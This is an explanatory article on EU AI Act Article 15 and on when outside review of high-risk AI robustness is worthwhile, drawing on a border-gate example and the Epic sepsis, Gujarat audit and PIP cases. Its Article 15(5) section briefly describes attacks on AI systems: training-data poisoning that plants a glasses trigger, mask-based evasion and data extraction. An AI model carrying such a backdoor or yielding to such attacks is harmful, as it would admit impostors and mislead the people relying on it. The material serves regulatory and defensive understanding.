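# Independent third-party review of the robustness of high-risk AI systems: when it is required and what it should examine

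## What robustness, high-risk and third-party review mean

An AI system is robust if it keeps performing as intended when its inputs, its surroundings or its own components differ from what its makers expected. In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust. These include some kinds of face recognition, recruitment software and AI in medical devices. Most suppliers may check for themselves that their systems meet the requirement. In a third-party review, a body independent of both the supplier and the user checks the system.

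The Act entered into force in August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, amended parts of the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain areas of use, such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

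### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at a border gate

At an automated airport border gate, a traveller places a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. Software compares the camera image with the photograph in the passport's chip and, at the same time, searches a police database for the face. Suppose the manufacturer tested the gate in a laboratory, with even light and patient volunteers, and found that it rarely made a mistake.

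The airport then installs the gate in front of a glass wall that faces west. On clear winter afternoons the sun is low behind the travellers, so their faces come out dark in the image. The gate turns away people with valid passports and fails to recognise people who are in the database. One evening it opens for a man carrying somebody else's passport and wearing a printed mask of that person's face.

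The laboratory result measures accuracy, or how often the gate is right under test conditions. The problem with the sun is one of robustness, because the conditions changed without anyone intending harm. The mask is an attack, and resistance to attack falls under cybersecurity in the AI Act. A gate may do well on one of these and badly on another. The airport cannot predict from the manufacturer's laboratory figure how the gate will perform in December, and a gate that copes with any light may still open for a mask.

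### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

All three properties appear in Article 15 of the Act. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Under Article 15(1), high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, and must perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no number for "appropriate". Articles 8 and 9 narrow the term somewhat by tying the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and by requiring that the remaining risk be acceptable. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, so a reviewer of the gate can ask to see the thresholds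 and the date they were recorded.

"Consistently" and "lifecycle" are harder to interpret because the Act defines neither. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that machine-learning researchers often measure consistency as the variance of a metric over time, but that how much variance is tolerable depends on the context. The border gate's low average error rate over the year would hide the failure that matters, its high error rate on December afternoons.

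Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 15(3), providers' instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. That paragraph covers only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, such as low sun.

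The choice of metric stays with the provider, and a great deal can hang on it. Researchers usually measure robustness as a difference:

loss of accuracy = accuracy on ordinary test data − accuracy on altered test data

A system is more robust if its performance drops less, but the size of the drop depends on the metric. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass the gate, ten of them are in the police database, and the gate never raises a false alarm. It finds nine of the ten in good light and four in low sun. The share of all travellers it classifies correctly drops only from 99.999% to 99.994%, but the share of wanted people it finds drops from 90% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some metrics than others, and suggest research into "robustness hacking", which means choosing a flattering metric.

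Article 15(4), on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly where the system interacts with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. At the gate, this could mean adding a second camera at another angle, or keeping the door shut and having an officer take over whenever the image is too dark.

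The same paragraph requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the gate updated its stored picture of each traveller after every successful crossing, one wrong match would put a stranger's face on file and make the next wrong match more likely. A system that no longer learns can also change its later inputs, because people react to its decisions. Article 15(4) does not explicitly cover that case, though Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty in Article 15(1) may.

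Article 15(5) deals with attackers. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must address these kinds of attack and weakness:

- data poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data, for example by slipping in doctored photographs so that anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses matches a certain passport;
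- model poisoning, where someone tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err, such as the printed mask;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or the data behind it;
- "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues would read it as flaws that allow someone to exploit a weakness specific to AI.

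To tell whether a weakness is specific to AI, they propose imagining that fixed rules written by people replace the AI model, and checking whether the weakness would disappear. The mask attack on a learned face matcher would probably count as AI-specific. A factory-set password on the door controller would not, because it would still be there after the replacement, but the provider still has to deal with it. Recital 76 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also covers the system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure.

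The two paragraphs also differ in strictness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness standard is slightly stricter because a provider has more control over faults and ordinary surroundings than over attackers who keep inventing new methods. This argument is plausible for a failing camera but weaker for the weather, which a provider cannot control. In practice the difference may be small, because the intended purpose, the state of the art and the balancing of risks under Articles 8 and 9 limit both duties.

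### Two meanings of "robustness"

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does, to cover both non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. Non-adversarial robustness is the ability to cope with noise and with distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital causes a distribution shift when it buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate manipulation. In the Act, non-adversarial robustness corresponds roughly to "robustness" in Article 15(4), and adversarial robustness to "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5).

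| At the gate | Term in machine learning | Place in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun darkens the faces | Distribution shift | Paragraph 4, robustness |
| A camera stops working | Fault | Paragraph 4, robustness |
| The gate learns from its own wrong matches | Feedback loop | Paragraph 4, robustness |
| A traveller wears a printed mask | Evasion, part of adversarial robustness | Paragraph 5, cybersecurity |
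| Someone doctors the training photographs | Data poisoning, part of adversarial robustness | Paragraph 5, cybersecurity |

Nolte and colleagues trace how the EU came to separate resilience to attack from robustness. In 2019, ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group on AI placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper kept it with robustness. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity, though Recital 27 of the final Act still has the older usage. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, however, defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidental causes. A certificate under that law can serve as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act, as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. An organisation that receives one should check what the certifier tested before assuming that it covers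 accidental causes, or even a particular kind of attack.

A reviewer who uses only paragraph 4 would test the gate in different light, with a dirty lens and with one camera unplugged, but could pass a gate that opens for a mask. They also would not check where the training photographs came from or whether an outsider could extract faces from the system. A reviewer who uses only paragraph 5 would test the gate against attacks but miss that it fails on sunny afternoons with no attacker present. They would also overlook the backup plan, the feedback loops and the organisational measures that the Act requires of providers only in paragraph 4.

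Some weaknesses fall under both paragraphs. If the gate matches faces badly in low sun, an impostor can choose to arrive when the sun is low. A contract for a "robustness review" should therefore name both paragraphs. Otherwise, a machine-learning laboratory may read it as a request for attacks, and a product-safety engineer as a request for fault tests.

Most of the research literature also differs from the law in that it concerns models, whereas the Act regulates whole systems. The gate consists of cameras, a face-matching model, a database, network connections and a door. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring each component to be assessed and the results combined into a judgement on the system. They add that combining the results is difficult because the components can depend on one another. For example, a face matcher with excellent published results gives little protection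 if the camera sends it an image too dark to show the person's features.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law. It must be a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law must require a third-party assessment of the product. AI in medical devices can qualify this way. The Omnibus narrowed this route. Under recital 7 of the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software that serves only convenience, performance or efficiency has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component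 if its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery, a common example in older accounts of the Act, has moved to a separate part of Annex I, as described in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Article 15 does not apply directly to products in that part.

A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III covers specific uses in eight areas, listed by the law firm Cuatrecasas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and training, jobs, essential services, policing, migration and borders, and the courts together with democratic processes. Having a human take part in the decision does not by itself exempt a system. A system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies, and must document that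 judgement and register the system.

Annex III covers face recognition used for "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people from a reference database without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude a gate that only compares a traveller's face with the passport chip, but include one that also searches a criminal database at the same time. They exclude a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors, because visitors step in front of it themselves. They also exclude a scanner that checks people against a terrorism watchlist before they enter a fenced square, provided that people knowingly stand in a marked zone and face the sensor.

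These last two examples are hard to reconcile with the border gate, where travellers also stand in front of a camera. The difference may be that the traveller knowingly takes part in the passport check but not in the second search. Low sun and printed masks can defeat both the gate and the stadium camera, but Article 15 does not require the stadium camera's provider to do anything about them.

### Who builds, who uses and who assesses

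The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. At the airport, the manufacturer of the gate is the provider and the border police are the deployer. The provider is responsible for meeting Article 15.

The provider also defines the intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions it specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Since the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose, the provider partly determines the standard by which its system is judged. A manufacturer could write that the gate is for windowless halls only. Its risk management would still have to address sunlight, because it must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes installing the gate near a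 window. A reviewer should compare the stated purpose with the sales material and with the place where the gate is installed.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines first-, second- and third-party assessment. A first-party assessment is one by the organisation that provides the object, here the manufacturer, or by a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is one by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the border police testing a gate before they buy it. A third-party assessment is one by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

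The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that no other organisation controls may still not be impartial if it hopes for more work from the manufacturer. The standard also defines testing and auditing separately. An engineer who sends volunteers through the gate at sunset is testing it, while one who collects the manufacturer's records and judges them against the requirements is auditing, which can be done without seeing the gate.

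Conformity assessment is the procedure for demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must ensure that it takes place before the system goes on the market or into service. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider does the whole assessment alone. In other cases a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII. Whether a provider needs a notified body depends on the type of system and the product law that applies to it. A company can also commission an outside review voluntarily, and that reviewer need not be a notified body.

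Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has accepted and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may choose whether to follow them. If a system follows a standard, authorities apply a legal presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Legislators gave delays in preparing these standards as one reason for the Omnibus. If a provider does not apply the standards in full, or if they leave a requirement uncovered, Article 17 requires the provider to document in its quality management system how it will meet the requirement.

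## Why commission an outside reviewer, and when it is worth the cost

Most providers may assess their own high-risk systems, so an outside review is often voluntary, and a provider or buyer must decide whether to pay for one. A provider knows more about its system than buyers and regulators do, and it gains from a favourable result. Even an honest provider tends to test the conditions it had in mind when it designed the system. An outsider with different interests and different data may therefore find weaknesses that the provider overlooked or did not want to find.

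The argument assumes that the outsider is competent and has no reason to please the provider. Neither is certain, as the cases below show.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

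Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Many probably relied on Epic's own information sheet, since health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out. Epic reported an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients:

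AUC = probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it

A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis by clinical and public-health criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUC fell to 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

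Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and said a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not think that Epic had miscalculated. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. This supports the third step of the argument without relying on the second, because it shows that a provider can honestly report a number that measures something other than what its customers wanted to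 know. The difference in definitions also means that the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 is not purely a failure of robustness. Some of it may come from moving the model to a new hospital and some from the stricter definition, and the study did not separate the two.

A later study at the same hospital calculated the AUC of the model's scores for 77,000 adults over three periods (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Such a model looks accurate when tested on complete records but gives little warning on the ward.

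Results elsewhere varied so much that a hospital could not have inferred its own from another's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside validations.

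### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different technique, addresses earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital adjust the model on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and Currey's team then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using scores produced in live operation. This time the outsiders largely confirmed the developer's figures, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The sites still differed widely:

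| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column matters too, because the AUC of 0.82 excludes nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one.

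Because sepsis is rare, a model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. Of 1,000 Michigan encounters in the study, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 flagged encounters, or 13%, involved sepsis.

Even the live study had a weakness, because an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore have helped a patient meet that definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this at the Mass General Brigham hospitals by hiding the scores from staff. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used. Under the definition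 that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the study counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In Wong and Currey's study, the same restriction had lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. The old problem may therefore have persisted in some hospitals and not in others.

The sepsis studies are strong evidence that testing by someone other than the developer reveals what the developer's figures leave out, but they are weaker evidence for third-party review. The researchers worked for hospitals that used or were considering the model, so under the ISO/IEC definitions they were closer to second parties. Their interest as users may have helped, since they wanted to know whether the alarm would work on their own wards. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) similarly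 found that another commercial model, which predicts when patients will get worse, had modest accuracy that differed between demographic groups.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The second step, that people distort results in their own favour, is hard to test on AI providers because an outsider rarely knows the true result to compare with the reported one. It is easier to test with pollution, since anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

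Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But a plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so the auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements.

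The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

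The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants that had kept the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

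The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another: higher pay alone would leave room for side payments, and checks alone would not stop a plant from rehiring a lenient auditor. Some false reporting also continued. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for robustness, unlike the milligram limits on chimney emissions, so a lenient AI reviewer has more room than a plant auditor to choose convenient tests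 without falsifying anything.

The trial covered outside auditors, so it is only indirect evidence about a provider's own tests. If outsiders who could lose their licence distorted their readings to keep a customer, a provider's own staff may feel at least as much pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Griffin and Tang's work on a credit rating agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

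The trial suggests that making an AI reviewer formally independent may achieve little while the system's provider selects and pays it. A buyer can choose the reviewer itself, fix the fee in advance and pay a second laboratory to repeat some of the tests. It should also be wary of a quote too low to cover the tests.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

*French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (FDAnews, 2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received silicone breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's notified body, part of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, approved the manufacturer's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of the implants, whose file named an approved brand of gel. But PIP had been filling implants with a different, unauthorised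 gel since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered this during their own visit in March 2010.

In 2004, PIP's purchase records showed that it bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that required it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, called such a mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

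TÜV has consistently replied that PIP deceived it. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud, and says that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not test the finished implants. The EU Court of Justice partly supported this view in 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary once it had signs that a device might not comply. As Palmer and Campbell explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court also confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect end users, and left national courts to decide whether the bodies must compensate those users.

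The French courts disagreed for years. A lower court held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to pay back damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In another set of cases, judges in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable in 2021, admitted the claims of 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021) and ordered it to pay each of them €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). The Cour de cassation partly quashed that ruling in 2023. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for certified implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and, by their own findings, TÜV should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon.

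However the liability question is settled, the certificate gave no protection against the fraud for more than seven years. TÜV assessed documents PIP had prepared, during visits PIP knew about. The commercial court in Toulon noted that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. An AI reviewer who reads the provider's test reports without running the system is in much the same position. The equivalent of analysing an implant would be to take the software from a gate already in use at an airport, confirm that it is the version in the test reports, and repeat some of the tests.

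PIP's conduct was criminal, and a review that would catch every determined fraud would be very expensive. But the auditors had records showing the mismatch in the gel purchases. A reviewer of an AI system could do a similar check by comparing the number of test images in a report with the number in the provider's storage logs.

### Objections and replies

An outside review costs money and takes time. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. For the system it assumed, worth about €170,000, verification would cost between 2% and 4% of the value. These estimates predate any practical experience with the Act, and a reviewer who must send hundreds of volunteers through a border gate at different hours would probably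 charge more. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amending law of 2026, projected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million from the whole package of changes, so the cost of outside review cannot be worked out from that figure.

The delay from an outside review may matter more than the fee. Dutta and colleagues collected scores for five and a half months before their hospitals considered using the model, and a useful sepsis alarm could have helped patients in that time. But Wong and Currey's study was the first outside validation of the new version across several health systems, and it appeared more than three years after that version's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A buyer can limit the delay by running the system silently beside the existing procedure, as Mass General Brigham did, or by starting at one site.

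Qualified reviewers are also scarce. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission listed delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the obstacles to applying the Act on time. The shortage is less serious for voluntary reviews, because universities and specialist laboratories can also do them. For unusual systems, though, the people who understand the technology best may all work for the provider or its competitors.

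Providers also worry about trade secrets. The sepsis researchers measured the model's accuracy without seeing its code, using scores and pat
records that their own hospitals held. This access was too limited to explain the result, and the Michigan researchers could only suspect that the model relied on doctors' orders. Confidentiality agreements can allow deeper access, and a provider's refusal to give any access is a reason for the buyer to be cautious.

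The most serious objection is false reassurance. A buyer who sees a certificate may stop checking, so a poor review can be worse than none. The PIP case and the old audits in Gujarat, where auditors told the regulator that plants complied when many did not, both support this objection. The danger is smaller if the reviewer states what they tested and what they left out. For example, Michigan's 0.82 is much less misleading next to the 30% of sepsis cases that the study had to exclude.

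The Gujarat audits show that reviewers' dependence on the companies they assess is a real problem, and that better rules can reduce it. The Act sets independence requirements for notified bodies, but the provider still normally chooses one and pays it. The Gujarat auditors worked under a similar arrangement.

### Why the EU mostly left review to providers

Recital 125 of the AI Act says that assessment by notified bodies is important for complex, risky systems. Outside regulated products, however, it limits the requirement at first to biometrics, because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks are different in nature. For example, a laboratory that knows how to test a lift may not know how to test software that ranks job applicants.

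In a June 2021 joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called instead for third-party assessment of high-risk AI in general before it reaches the market.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because the recital is mainly about who is able to do the work, while the authorities were concerned with how much protection people need. Requiring thousands of reviews from bodies without the skills would have produced certificates of little value. But a shortage of assessors does not make a provider's own assessment more reliable, and the argument for limiting outside review weakens as assessors gain experience. In the meantime, a hospital or employer that buys a self-assessed system has to decide for itself whether to rely on the provider's assessment.

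### When a voluntary review is worth paying for

A rough calculation helps to organise that decision:

expected benefit = p × q × H

The expected benefit of a review is p × q × H, where p is the chance that a serious weakness remains after the provider's own tests, q is the chance that the reviewer finds it and somebody fixes it, and H is the harm this prevents. The review is worth buying if that benefit exceeds the fee plus the cost of the delay. If p is 10%, q is 50% and H is €2 million, the expected benefit is €100,000. If the reviewer only reads documents and q drops to 5%, the benefit is €10,000, which would not justify a €30,000 fee. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but even guesses are enough to tell whether the decision is close.

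H depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. If the gate wrongly rejects a traveller, they can walk to an officer's desk. In sepsis, each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research that Dutta and colleagues cite. Harm also adds up when one system makes many decisions. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects one applicant does limited damage, but if a hundred employers use the tool, the same fault could shut a person out of a whole line of work, and they may never find out.

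The other criteria mostly affect p. One is exposure to attackers, who look for cases the provider did not think of. This matters for a border gate, which some people would gain from fooling, but much less for a sepsis alarm, which needs a review mainly for other reasons.

Differences between test and use conditions deserve particular weight because the evidence for them is strongest. A buyer should ask where and when the provider collected its test data, how it defined a correct answer and which cases it excluded. If the answers do not match the buyer's setting, the provider's figures are weak evidence of how the system will perform there.

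Novelty raises p because there is no record of failures to learn from. A new version can count as new even if it keeps a familiar name, as with Epic's second model, which replaced the original technique. But a long record helps only if somebody has kept track of the errors. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan study appeared.

The provider's stake in the result matters most when the provider has discretion over it. A start-up whose only large contract depends on passing a test has a strong interest in which metric is chosen. The buyer's project manager also has a stake, and may have promised the system by a certain date, so a review that the buyer commissions should also report to someone other than the project manager.

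| | Border gate with database search | Hospital sepsis alarm | Software that sorts job applications by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Serious if it admits an impostor | Possibly fatal | Minor, easy to correct |
| Exposure to attackers | High | Low | Low |
| Test and use conditions | Differ with light and site | Differ between hospitals | Usually similar |
| Novelty | Depends on the matcher | High after a change of version | Low |
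| Provider's stake | High in a large public contract | High | Low |
| Outside review | Worthwhile, including attacks | Worthwhile, on local patients | Seldom worth the fee |

Grave and irreversible harm, together with any one other criterion, is usually reason enough for a review, so adding up the rows as points would be a mistake. If the harm is small and easy to correct, a buyer may do better to spend the money on monitoring the system in use.

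### What frameworks outside the EU ask for

Other frameworks use some of the same criteria, but few require a reviewer from outside the organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. An organisation can follow it without hiring an outside firm, and how far it consults others depends on its own tolerance for risk.

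Banks have faced this problem for longer, because they have used mathematical models for decades to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance that called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand a model, have no stake in its approval and have enough standing to get it changed. These validators could work for the bank if they had not developed the model and did not use it. The guidance asked for more rigorous validation of models that mattered more to the bank. Banks also had to validate models they bought from vendors, even when the vendor kept the details secret. Hospitals that installed the sepsis model without a local check did less than this guidance expected of a bank that bought a credit model.

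Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies should try to obtain verification or certification before offering "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and recruitment, but this is not a condition of sale. The Act also directs public bodies to give priority to verified or certified products, so a company that wants government customers has a commercial reason to pay for the review.

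The British government has focused on the supply of reviewers. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance set out plans for professional standards and a skills framework, along with an £11 million innovation fund, and let companies and their customers decide whether to commission a review. These measures address the concern in recital 125 about inexperienced assessors, but they do less about the problem in Gujarat, where qualified auditors misreported what they were supposed to measure.

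## When the EU AI Act requires a third party

Article 43 of the AI Act requires an outside review of certain high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service. Whether a system needs one depends on which part of the Act makes it high-risk, and only loosely on how much harm it could do. For example, a company that sells software for picking out faces in a crowd will, for now, need a notified body to assess it, while a company may assess its own software for ranking job applicants.

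The Digital Omnibus rewrote the part of Article 43 on products and left the part on Annex III uses unchanged. To find the right procedure, a provider can go through these cases in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. The system is high-risk because it belongs to a product under a law in Section B of Annex I, such as the laws on machinery, cars or aircraft. That law determines who assesses it, and Article 43 does not apply.
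2. The system is high-risk and comes under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the laws on toys, lifts or medical devices. The provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it.
3. The system appears in Annex III but qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). It is then not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment.
4. The system appears in point 1 of Annex III, on biometrics. A notified body must assess it, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.
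5. The system appears in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The provider assesses it alone.

Special rules can change who carries out an assessment. They apply to public authorities, companies that build on their own general-purpose models, and very large online platforms. An assessment can also be postponed in an emergency.

### Biometric systems while standards are missing

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and software that infers sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity from a person's face or body. The provider of such a system may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are lacking. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the provider must use a notified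 body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- it has applied the harmonised standard only in part, or not at all;
- common specifications exist but it has not applied them;
- the standard carries an official restriction, in which case the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

No harmonised standard for robustness exists yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Following that standard does not allow a provider to use internal control, because Article 43(1) concerns standards for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3 (Article 17). A provider of face-search software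 could therefore follow the new standard in full and still need a notified body.

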